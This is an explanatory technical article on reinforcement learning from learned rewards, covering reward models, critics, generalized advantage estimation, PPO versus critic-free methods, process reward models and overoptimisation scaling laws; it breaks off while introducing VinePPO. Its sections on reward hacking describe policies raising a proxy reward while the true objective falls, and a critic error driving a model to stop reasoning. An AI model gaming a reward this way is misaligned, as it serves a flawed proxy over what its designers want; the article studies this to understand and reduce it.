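# Value functions, process reward models and verifiers as a second source of error in reinforcement learning from a learned reward

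## What do reward models, critics, verifiers and process reward models each estimate?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its actions with a number called a reward and making high-reward actions more likely. Developers of large language models first train a model to predict text, and later use reinforcement learning to make it more helpful or better at mathematics and programming. The model being trained is called the policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The true objective, R*, is what the designers want from the policy. A computer can seldom measure R*, since there is no formula for qualities such as helpfulness, so training uses a substitute, the reward signal R̂, which comes from another model or from a program that checks answers.

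R̂ is an estimate of R*, and long training on an estimate tends to expose its errors. Most research on the problem studies only that estimate. Many training systems also contain a critic, or value function, which predicts R̂ before the response is complete, so the policy learns partly from a prediction of a proxy. The reward model and the critic are easy to confuse because the same kind of network, and sometimes the same network, can serve as either.

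### One prompt through training

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) uses a prompt that asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers. One response starts 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and then gives 10 instead of 8. At each step t, the state sₜ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action aₜ is the next token, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gives that token.

Once the response is complete, something has to score it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) a reward model does this. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, describe the usual construction: a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number at the last token. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. The loss for a pair is

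−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the other one and σ the logistic function. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. Many systems also subtract a penalty in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the model it started as.

Scoring the Fibonacci list requires no preference data, because a verifier, in this case a few lines of code, can compare the response with the correct list and return 1 or 0. Other verifiers run a test suite on a program or use a language model to judge whether an answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of the response, not only the end, so a good one would give a low score at the seventh number.

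A single score at the end does not show which token deserved it. The next few definitions deal with that. The return from position t is the sum of the rewards still to come,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 and a reward only at the last token, the return is the same number at every position, namely R̂. The value of a state is the average return when the current policy continues from it, V^π(sₜ) = E[Gₜ | sₜ]. Q^π(sₜ, aₜ) is the same average after one particular next token, and the advantage of that token is the difference:

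A(sₜ, aₜ) = Q^π(sₜ, aₜ) − V^π(sₜ)

Suppose that after "0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5" the policy writes 8 with probability 0.75. If it writes 8, it completes the list correctly with probability 0.8, and if it writes anything else, it fails. The value of the state is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Writing 8 has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and writing 10 has an advantage of 0 − 0.6 = −0.6.

In real training nobody knows these averages. The critic V is a network that estimates them, by regression on the returns that the policy's own responses brought in. Its error e(s) is the gap between V(s) and the true average V^π(s). Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) then turns the critic's predictions into advantages:

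δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the critic's predictions for later states instead of the rewards received. Relying on these predictions is called bootstrapping. At λ = 1, the predictions for later states cancel and Âₜ = Gₜ − V(sₜ).

Last comes the update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) maximises

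E[ min( ρₜÂₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Âₜ ) ]

where ρₜ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. A positive advantage pushes the probability up and a negative one pushes it down. The clipping takes away any gain from moving ρₜ further than ε past 1 in the favoured direction, which keeps single updates small. With λ = 0 and an accurate critic, the whole −0.6 lands on the token 10, and the six correct numbers before it go unpunished.

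### Why PPO came first and why many projects dropped the critic

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that early RLHF systems relied mostly on PPO. A single reward for a response of several hundred tokens is a noisy guide to any one token, and Wei and colleagues show that, under fairly mild assumptions, the upper bound on this noise grows in proportion to the number of actions. PPO was attractive because its critic reduces the noise and spreads credit over tokens.

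Training with a critic is complex. Zheng and colleagues count four models that have to work together: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a frozen reference copy for the KL penalty. They also found that training was sensitive to its settings and that many runs failed. Then DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, reached strong results in mathematical reasoning with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. Open-source projects largely followed, citing lower memory use, simpler code and distrust of the critics' value estimates, according to Wei and colleagues.

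GRPO samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards with one another. The advantage of response i is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and s its standard deviation. A variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division, because dividing by s changes how much weight each prompt gets. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each response with the mean of the others:

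Âᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(G−1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ

The RLOO advantage equals the Dr. GRPO advantage times G/(G−1). If three of four Fibonacci lists are correct, the wrong one gets an advantage of −0.75 under Dr. GRPO, −1 under RLOO and about −1.7 under GRPO. Every token in the wrong list gets the same advantage, including the six correct Fibonacci numbers. If all four lists are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

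Critics have since come back into some use. In more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues found PPO, which uses a critic, generally ahead of the critic-free GRPO with small batches, and GRPO catching up with larger ones.

### The chain from objective to update

Training with a critic follows the chain R* → R̂ → V → advantage → update. An error can enter at every step, but some steps are learned from different data and others are not learned from data at all.

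| Link | What it learns from | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| R* → R̂ | Preference labels, step labels, or stored answers and tests | Labels that miss what people want; poor scores on unfamiliar responses; a checker that passes wrong answers or fails correct ones |
| R̂ → V | Rewards of the current policy's own responses | Too few samples; a policy that has changed since the critic's last fit; targets that contain the critic's own earlier errors |
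| V → advantage | Nothing: it is arithmetic on rewards and predictions | Critic error at the current state and, when λ is below 1, at later states |
| Advantage → update | The sampled tokens and their advantages | Noise in small batches; responses from an outdated policy |

In GRPO and RLOO the group's own rewards take the place of V. The first link stays exactly as it was.

The critic is trained to predict R̂, so even a critic with no error reproduces every fault of the reward model. If the reward model overrates long answers, an accurate critic will predict a higher score as soon as a response looks likely to run long. The critic's accuracy on R̂ gives no information about R*.

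Unlike R̂, V also depends on the policy. A reward model gives a particular finished response the same score throughout training. The correct value of "0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5" rises as the policy gets better at finishing the list, so the critic's estimate has to rise too.

An ordinary reward model does not also work as a critic, although the two usually share an architecture. Nikulkov trained reward models in the standard way on seven base models and tested how often they picked the better of two responses. They chose correctly 84 to 94 per cent of the time when scoring complete responses, but only 48 to 60 per cent of the time when scoring the first half of each response, where guessing gives 50. The standard loss uses only the score at the last token, so the scores at earlier tokens are not trained to estimate anything.

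### Baseline, bootstrap target and reward

Nikulkov then added two terms to the loss. The first moves the score at each token towards the final score, as a critic does when it learns from complete returns (a Monte Carlo target). The second moves it towards the score at the next token, as a critic does when it learns by bootstrapping. Accuracy on half-finished responses rose to 89 per cent for the largest model, and accuracy on complete ones hardly changed. PPO could then use the same model to give the reward and to predict it, which cut peak memory by 27 per cent without making the policy worse.

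A reinforcement learning algorithm can use a learned evaluator in three ways, and what the evaluator was trained to predict does not determine which. As a baseline, the algorithm subtracts the evaluator's prediction for the current state from the return to reduce noise, which leaves the expected update unchanged if the prediction does not depend on the action. As a bootstrap target, the evaluator's prediction for a later state stands in for reward that has not yet arrived. As the reward, the evaluator's score is what the policy maximises.

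A PPO critic does the first two jobs, or only the first when λ = 1. A verifier or a PRM usually does the third. PRMs cause the most confusion because developers often train them to predict whether a partial solution will end in a correct answer, which is what a critic estimates under a 0-or-1 verifier. Nikulkov's model, trained only on outcome labels, also worked as a PRM. It scored 44.9 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, though a much larger PRM trained on step labels scored 78.3.

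A critic predicts R̂, and the rewards that come in during training keep correcting its predictions. When a PRM supplies the reward, its score is R̂, and nothing later in training corrects it. If a critic overrates a step, the error is in its estimate of the proxy, but if the PRM does so, the error is in the proxy itself, and training rewards the policy for writing more such steps.

### What counts as reward hacking

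In loose usage reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that fails to serve the true objective, or damages it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

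J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it.

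The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time, and nothing else, earns 0.5 from the proxy and 0.5 in truth. Cleaning the attic 40 per cent of the time and the kitchen always earns 0.4 from the proxy and 1.4 in truth, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Language models are stochastic policies, so the theorem offers little hope of a learned reward that is safe to optimise without limit. However, it doesn't give the probability that training will find a change that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative.

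The definition compares reward functions, so it applies to a PRM that supplies the reward. A critic that serves only as a baseline is not a reward function, so a policy cannot hack it in this sense.

### The gold-model test

Measuring the damage a flawed reward does in practice is hard, because people would have to supply R* repeatedly throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters to stand in for R*. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score, using both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

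The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The gold score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, and β shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also fit new data up to n = 60,000. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

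The gold model is a stand-in, and the test leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want. The test therefore probably underestimates the damage in RLHF.

Later work has extended the curve in several directions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy on preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model, when GPT-4's verdicts take the place of the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, filled a gap that Gao and colleagues had left, the effect of the amount of preference data. In their theory the achievable gain grows roughly as

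√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the designers allow. Where data are the limit, doubling the gain means raising M to about its fourth power. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the square root of log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold score when the labels were free of noise. Plain log M did almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact shape is less certain than the slowness of the growth.

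A reward model's accuracy on a test set is a weak guide to the quality of the policy optimized against it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then used each in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies. Proxies of similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the resulting policy's quality was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

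Best-of-n has no critic, yet its gold score also rises and then falls, so over-optimisation can occur without one. It is harder to tell from these experiments whether a critic makes over-optimisation worse. The reward model's error correlates more strongly with results under best-of-n than under PPO, which Wen and colleagues attribute to best-of-n being more local and stable. Errors in PPO's critic could also explain the difference, and comparing the two methods cannot separate these explanations.

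## When can an error in the critic change what the policy learns?

An error in the critic can change what the policy learns only if it is in the prediction for a later state and training bootstraps from that prediction. λ sets how strong the effect is. An error in the prediction for the current state cancels out on average, however large it is.

### A wrong baseline cancels on average

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward J fastest. That direction is

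∇J = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes the token aₜ more likely. Training replaces the true advantage A with an estimate, which at λ = 1 is Gₜ − V(sₜ), and V(sₜ) is the same number whichever token the policy picks. Write b(s) for any number of this kind. Its average contribution to the gradient at state s is

Σₐ π(a | s) b(s) ∇log π(a | s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

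because the probabilities of all the tokens sum to 1 whatever the parameters are. The proof never uses the accuracy of b(s). Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, make the same point: adding an arbitrary function of the state leaves their theorems intact, though it can greatly change the variance.

The Fibonacci prompt shows how the cancellation works. After "0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5" the state is worth 0.6, and the policy writes 8 with probability 0.75. Take 10 as the only alternative, and suppose the critic puts the value of the state at 5.6, which is absurd for a reward that never exceeds 1. The advantage of 8 falls from 0.2 to −4.8 and that of 10 from −0.6 to −5.6, so training now pushes down whichever token the policy samples. Sampling 8 moves the logit of 8 (the raw score behind its probability) by 0.25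 times the advantage, and sampling 10 moves it by −0.75 times the advantage. The average push on 8 is therefore

0.75 × 0.25 × (−4.8) + 0.25 × (−0.75) × (−5.6) = 0.15

An accurate critic gives exactly the same average, 0.15, but with less noise. A single sample pushes the logit by 0.05 or 0.45 with the accurate critic and by −1.2 or 4.2 with the absurd one, so with the absurd critic it takes far more samples for the average to show.

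The baseline error cancels in the expected gradient at the policy that generated the responses. PPO often takes several steps on one batch, and its clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently. After the first step, a large baseline error can therefore affect which tokens reach the clipping limit, which makes the cancellation only approximate.

### Bootstrapping lets the error through

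*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) introduced the GAE family and showed that an advantage estimate adds no bias if it is an estimate of Q that is right on average, minus any function of what came before the action. With λ = 1, the estimate of Q is the return Gₜ, which is right on average, so it meets this condition. With λ below 1, the estimate of Q includes the critic's predictions for later states, which depend on the action because the token the policy picks determines which states come next.

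The size of the problem follows from a short calculation. Let γ = 1, as is usual for language models, and write V(s) = V^π(s) + e(s), with e = 0 at the end of the response, where there is nothing left to predict. Each δₜ then changes by e(sₜ₊₁) − e(sₜ). The estimate Âₜ adds up the δ's with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on, so the error at the state l tokens ahead comes in with weight λ^(l−1) and goes out again with weight λ^l. The total error in Âₜ is

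−e(sₜ) + (1−λ) Σ λ^(l−1) e(sₜ₊ₗ), summed over l ≥ 1

The term −e(sₜ) is a baseline error and cancels in expectation, but the sum does not. The sum makes a token look better if the token leads to states the critic overrates, and worse if it leads to states the critic underrates.

Now suppose the critic values the current state correctly at 0.6 but values the list with the wrong seventh number at 0.9 instead of 0. With λ = 0, the estimated advantage of 10 is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which is higher than the 0.2 for 8, so the expected update makes the wrong number more likely. With λ = 0.95, a mistake about that one state has a weight of only 0.05 and hardly matters unless the critic keeps making it. If the response continues for 30 more tokens and the critic is 0.9 too high throughout, the weighted errors add up to about 0.71, and the push towards 8 shrinks to roughly an eighth of its proper size.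 With 43 or more such tokens, the push is towards 10. With λ = 1, these errors have no effect, because the update uses the wrong list's final reward, which is 0.

Even an error that is the same in every state can harm learning. If the critic overrates every unfinished response by c, the sum equals c(1 − λ^(D−1)), where D is the number of tokens left, counting the current one. This is zero for a token that ends the response and, at λ = 0.95, 0.99c for a token with D = 100. A uniformly optimistic critic therefore biases the policy towards continuing rather than stopping, and a uniformly pessimistic one does the opposite.

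Schulman and colleagues also interpret GAE as a form of reward shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from a state s to a state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. When the rewards are summed with the usual discount γ, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(sₜ), and the advantages don't change. GAE amounts to shaping with Φ = V and then discounting more steeply, by γλ. This adds the critic's prediction for a state when the policy enters it, but subtracts only the fraction λ of that prediction one token later. With λ below 1, the critic therefore acts slightly like a reward, and the policy can gain estimated advantage by moving to states the critic overrates. The returns that follow will eventually reveal the error, though, if the critic can represent the right values.

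Schulman and colleagues point out that a discount γ below 1 biases the gradient even if the critic is accurate, because it gives distant rewards less weight in the objective, whereas λ below 1 biases the gradient only if the critic is inaccurate. In their experiments the best λ was much lower than the best γ, probably for this reason.

### How much of an update comes from the critic

For a response with a single reward at the end and D tokens left, the estimate can also take the form

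Âₜ = −V(sₜ) + (1−λ) Σ λ^(l−1) V(sₜ₊ₗ) + λ^(D−1) R̂, summed over l from 1 to D−1

With λ = 0.95 and 100 tokens left, the actual reward has a weight of about 0.006 at the first token. The critic's predictions for later states have the other 0.994, and about half of that falls on the next 14 tokens. The small weight on the reward doesn't cause bias if the critic is accurate, because its predictions already include the expected reward. But if the critic is wrong, the actual reward does almost nothing to correct that update.

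This form also lets us test a claim by Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), whose *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* studies PPO on long chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Their method, VC-PPO, trains the critic with λ = 1 but computes the policy's advantages with λ = 0.95. To justify using different values, they rewrite the policy gradient much as above, drop the term −V(sₜ), and conclude that "plugging in an arbitrary value function does not introduce additional bias". This is true for the baseline −V(sₜ), and for everything at λ = 1. At λ = 0.95 it is false, as the Fibonacci example shows, because the multi-step returns still contain the predictions V(sₜ₊ₗ). Schulman and colleagues had already stated that multi-step estimates of this kind are unbiased only for the correct value function.

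A weaker version of the claim is true. The policy and critic can in principle use different values of λ, because the bias depends on the critic's error and not on which λ produced the critic. If training the critic on complete returns makes it more accurate, using different values reduces the bias. VC-PPO attributes PPO's failure to a badly initialised critic that distorts the advantages, and this explanation only makes sense if a critic can bias the policy.

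A fixed λ has a further drawback, which is that its reach is the same for every response. The weights (1−λ)λ^(l−1) average the critic's errors over roughly the next 1/(1−λ) tokens, or 20 tokens at λ = 0.95, and 20 tokens is a fifth of a short answer but a tiny part of a long chain of thought. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, therefore let λ depend on the response length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

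The reach becomes αl tokens, a constant fraction of the response. Wei and colleagues work out that the weight of the final reward at the first token then approaches e^(−1/α) for long responses instead of falling towards zero. The constant α makes an enormous difference:

| Setting | Weight of the final reward at the first token, 100-token response | Same, 10,000-token response |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ = 0.95 | 0.006 | about 10⁻²²³ |
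| Length-adaptive, α = 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Length-adaptive, α = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Length-adaptive, α = 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

VAPO uses α = 0.05. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the full system scored 60 and the same system without length-adaptive λ scored 45. For responses under 400 tokens, this setting bootstraps more heavily than λ = 0.95 does. In a 10,000-token response, it raises λ to 0.998 and extends the reach from 20 tokens to 500. As the table shows, the reward still doesn't reach the early tokens directly, so that cannot explain the gain. The reward does directly affect the updates for tokens near the end. Elsewhere, the update averages over many more predictions, so errors that fluctuate from token to token partly cancel, but errors that persist through the response remain.

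### More samples remove noise but not bias

Developers accept this risk to reduce noise, since a prediction a few tokens ahead leaves out most of the randomness in the rest of the response. Schulman and colleagues still consider bias the worse problem, because it can make training settle on a poor solution even with unlimited samples, whereas more samples can compensate for noise.

Wei and colleagues turn this trade-off into a formula. They compare gradients by direction alone, since popular optimisers such as AdamW largely ignore a gradient's length. Let g be the true gradient of the expected reward and μ the average gradient that a method would produce over endless sampling. The method's alignment c is the cosine of the angle between μ and g. Its noise scale ν is the variance of the gradient from one response, divided by ‖μ‖². A batch of B responses averages B of these gradients into ĝ,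 which divides the variance by B, so

E‖ĝ‖² = ‖μ‖² (1 + ν/B)

The component of ĝ along g is c‖μ‖ on average. Dividing this by the typical length of ĝ gives the expected cosine similarity to the true gradient:

E[cos(ĝ, g)] ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

The approximation is good when the length of the batch gradient varies little between batches. As B grows, the term ν/B approaches zero and the similarity rises towards its upper limit, c. Critic bias lowers this limit, and increasing the batch size does not raise it.

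Suppose, to take invented numbers, that PPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 1,000, and that GRPO, with no critic to bias it, has c = 1 and ν = 4,000. With 100 responses per batch PPO's expected similarity is 0.27 and GRPO's 0.16, so the biased method points closer to the truth. With 100,000 responses the figures are 0.90 and 0.98. The lines cross at

B* = (c²ₚₚₒ ν_GRPO − c²_GRPO νₚₚₒ) / (c²_GRPO − c²ₚₚₒ)

which here is about 11,800.

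Wei and colleagues tested the formula on simulated control tasks, where they could find the true gradient. In these tasks a small network swings up a pole (Pendulum) or drives a running robot (HalfCheetah). They froze each policy at several points in training and estimated its true gradient from about two million episodes. They then measured c and ν at a single large batch size and used them to predict the similarity at six smaller ones, with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, every PPO estimator had lower alignment than GRPO from update 500 onwards, and PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. The most heavily bootstrapped version lost more alignment as training went on, as one would expect if the critic's errors were growing or the policy were moving towards them.

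Noise grew with the length of the task. In HalfCheetah, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 for episodes of 5 actions to about 4,000 for episodes of 200. At a noise scale of 4,000, a batch of 4,000 reaches only 71 per cent of the ceiling c, and reaching 95 per cent takes a batch of about 37,000. A method with a lower ceiling and much less noise can therefore be the better choice until batches are very large. Wei and colleagues saw the same general pattern when training language models, but they tested the formula itself only on the control tasks.

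Even a method with perfect alignment follows the reward model's mistakes, because g is the gradient of the expected reward R̂. Also, c does not measure the direction of the bias. An alignment of 0.9 means an angle of about 26 degrees, whichever way the extra component points. That component may have little effect if its direction changes at each update, but its effect builds up over training if it always points towards the same kind of overrated response.

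### Critics that see more than the policy

One way to reduce critic error is to give the critic information that the policy lacks, such as the correct answer. This seems likely to introduce a bias of its own, but under one condition it does not. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, state it for language models: the extra information z must be independent of the current token, given the text so far. The baseline proof then goes through almost unchanged, because the average splits into two factors:

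E[ b(sₜ, z) ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) | sₜ ] = E[ b(sₜ, z) | sₜ ] × E[ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) | sₜ ] = 0

A stored reference answer satisfies the condition because it existed before the policy generated anything. The grading rubric and the other responses in the group, along with their rewards, also satisfy it. The rest of the same response, its final reward and any verifier feedback on it do not, because they may depend on the token in question. A critic given the final reward can predict it perfectly at every token. All the advantages at λ = 1 are then R̂ − R̂ = 0, so the policy learns nothing even though the critic has no prediction error.

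Venkatraman and colleagues observe that the leave-one-out average in RLOO is already a privileged critic in this sense, because it predicts a response's reward from the rewards of the other responses, and it needs no training. The group mean in Dr. GRPO breaks the condition because it includes the response's own reward. But Dr. GRPO's advantages are a rescaling of RLOO's, so the expected gradient still points in exactly the right direction.

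With an imperfect critic, the condition guarantees an unbiased gradient only at λ = 1. When λ is below 1, the privileged critic must also be accurate, like any other critic. Outside language models, *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) similarly proves that signals derived from the environment's hidden state, even an expert's choice of action, leave the policy gradient unbiased when they enter through the correct value function.

 

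The critic still needs all of the policy's input. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) notes that a mismatch between the critic's input and the policy's can bias the gradient, and that earlier work proposed giving the critic the policy's input as well. For a language model, this means giving the critic the full text so far along with the extra information.

It is less clear how much privileged critics help in practice. Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with λ = 1 throughout, so the extra information could help only by reducing noise. The privileged critic beat the ordinary one in all four comparisons, though with only two or three runs of each. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the critic saw the solved grid and could judge a move without working out the puzzle. In mathematics, Wei and colleagues found that privileged information made the critic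 much better but hardly improved the policy. At the last token, their privileged critic accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in returns, against 53 per cent for an ordinary critic, but the accuracy of the resulting policies differed by at most 0.9 points at any batch size. These runs bootstrapped only lightly (α = 1.5), so most of the ordinary critic's error probably acted as baseline error and cancelled.

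### What the older theory guarantees

Long before language models, researchers asked whether a critic could be wrong and still give the exact gradient while the policy relied on it fully. Sutton and colleagues proved that it can. Their critic f(s, a), with parameters w, estimates the value of each action and not only of each state, and it has to meet two requirements. It must have the smallest possible squared error on the states and actions that the policy produces, and it must be "compatible" with the policy:

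∇_w f(s, a) = ∇_θ log π(a | s)

At the smallest squared error, the derivative with respect to w is zero, so E[(Q^π − f) ∇_w f] = 0. Substituting the compatibility condition gives

E[ (Q^π(s, a) − f(s, a)) ∇_θ log π(a | s) ] = 0

This is the error that would enter the policy gradient if f replaced Q^π. The critic may be wrong about every action, but its errors are orthogonal to every direction in which the policy's parameters can move. Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) reached a closely related result. Their later paper, *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, states it in terms of the critic's features, which should ideally span a subspace determined by the form of the policy.

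The critics in PPO don't meet these requirements. A compatible critic needs one weight for each parameter of the policy, and Sutton and colleagues cite Tsitsiklis's remark that a critic linear in those features may be the only kind that qualifies. A PPO critic is a nonlinear network that predicts the value of states. The theorem is useful here mainly because it shows that the effect of a critic's error depends on whether the error varies with the action in a way the policy can follow, not on the error's size.

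For critics that are not compatible, Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues (2009), in *Natural Actor–Critic Algorithms*, derived the bias that results from full bootstrapping (λ = 0). Let d(s) be the share of time that the policy spends in state s, V(s) the critic's prediction once it has settled, and U(s) the prediction one gets by looking a step ahead, from the next reward and the critic's value for the next state. The bias in the gradient is

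Σₛ d(s) [∇U(s) − ∇V(s)]

They also show that the gap between U and V averages to zero over the states the policy visits, so a critic can be right on average by this measure and still bias the policy. Differentiating that zero average gives the bias as Σₛ [V(s) − U(s)] ∇d(s). In this form, the update steers the policy towards states where the critic's prediction V is higher than the one-step lookahead value U. The GAE formula shows the same bias towards overrated states.

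Bhatnagar and colleagues then prove that the policy converges to a small neighbourhood of the local maxima of the expected reward if the critic's approximation error is small. These were the first convergence proofs for methods in which the policy's own update bootstraps. The critic has to learn on a faster schedule than the policy, so that it has nearly converged for the current policy at each policy update. A later variant, *A Convergent Online Single Time Scale Actor Critic Algorithm*, uses one schedule for both and also converges to a neighbourhood, whose size the designer can control. The proofs of Bhatnagar and colleagues assume a finite number of states and a critic that is linear in fixed features, so they don't carry over to a transformer trained with PPO. They do make it plausible that a small critic error causes a small loss of reward rather than a collapse, but they give no guarantee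 when the error is large.

### A critic that keeps up with the policy

If e(s) = 0 in every state, both parts of the error formula are zero. For any λ, the expected value of Âₜ is then the true advantage under R̂, and the expected policy gradient is exactly the gradient of expected R̂. Any remaining error in the expected gradient, relative to R*, comes from the reward signal. Designers could choose λ purely to reduce noise.

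Keeping e at zero is harder than getting it there once, because the correct value changes with the policy. If the chance of success after 8 rises from 0.8 to 0.95 and the critic still predicts 0.8, it underestimates the value of that state by 0.15, and bootstrapping from it gives 8 too little credit. Where the policy has become worse, the critic still predicts the old, higher success rate, and the update pulls the policy towards states where it now succeeds less often. A critic that learns quickly enough corrects both errors within a few updates, but a slower one keeps producing new errors for as long as the policy keeps changing.

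## How inaccurate are critics for language models, and what behaviour do their errors cause?

Critics for language models predict fairly well which responses will succeed, but they are often wrong about which step determined the outcome. In most experiments, these errors make learning slower or noisier. In one well-documented case, however, a critic's error led a model to stop reasoning, although the reward did not obviously favour short answers.

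### Checking a critic against Monte Carlo values

Researchers can't compute the true value of a state exactly, but they can easily estimate it because a language model can continue from any piece of text. They cut a response off partway, have the current policy finish it many times, and average the rewards. This average is the state's Monte Carlo value, and subtracting it from the critic's prediction gives an estimate of the critic error e.

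With a reward of 0 or 1 and a true success rate p, the standard error of an average over K continuations is

√( p(1 − p) / K )

For p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.03 with 256 continuations and 0.17 with 9. Precise estimates therefore need many continuations. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, generated about 5.9 million to check two critics at five points in training.

A critic's training loss takes no extra work to monitor, but it can be low even when the critic's value estimates are badly wrong. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) found this in simulated walking robots, before anyone trained language models with PPO. The critics fitted their training targets closely, even on new data, yet missed the true value by about 50 per cent. The targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions, so a critic could match them without matching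 the rewards.

Even these critics helped, since robots trained with them earned almost ten times as much reward as robots trained with no baseline. A better critic would have helped more, because the gradient was much less noisy with a baseline that Ilyas and colleagues fitted to five million samples from the current policy. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, later traced part of the problem to critics that get stuck in local optima. They searched among slightly altered copies of the critic for one that fitted the returns better, and the resulting policies earned more reward.

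Explained variance is another cheap measure. It compares the critic's predictions with the returns G that the policy actually received:

1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

Explained variance is 1 if the critic predicts every return perfectly, 0 if its prediction is a constant, and negative if subtracting its prediction adds noise. *EVPO* (2026) reports that the sign of explained variance reliably predicts whether a critic helps or hurts language model training. That fits the critic's job as a baseline, which is to remove noise. Explained variance is a weaker test of a critic used as a bootstrap target, because a critic can score well by telling easy problems from hard ones even if it can't tell a good next step from a bad one.

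### Choosing between alternative next steps

In *VinePPO* (2025, first released in 2024), Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues investigated why methods without a critic did as well as PPO. They trained RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion) on the competition problems in MATH and the easier school problems in GSM8K. To estimate the true value of each reasoning step, they sampled 256 continuations from it.

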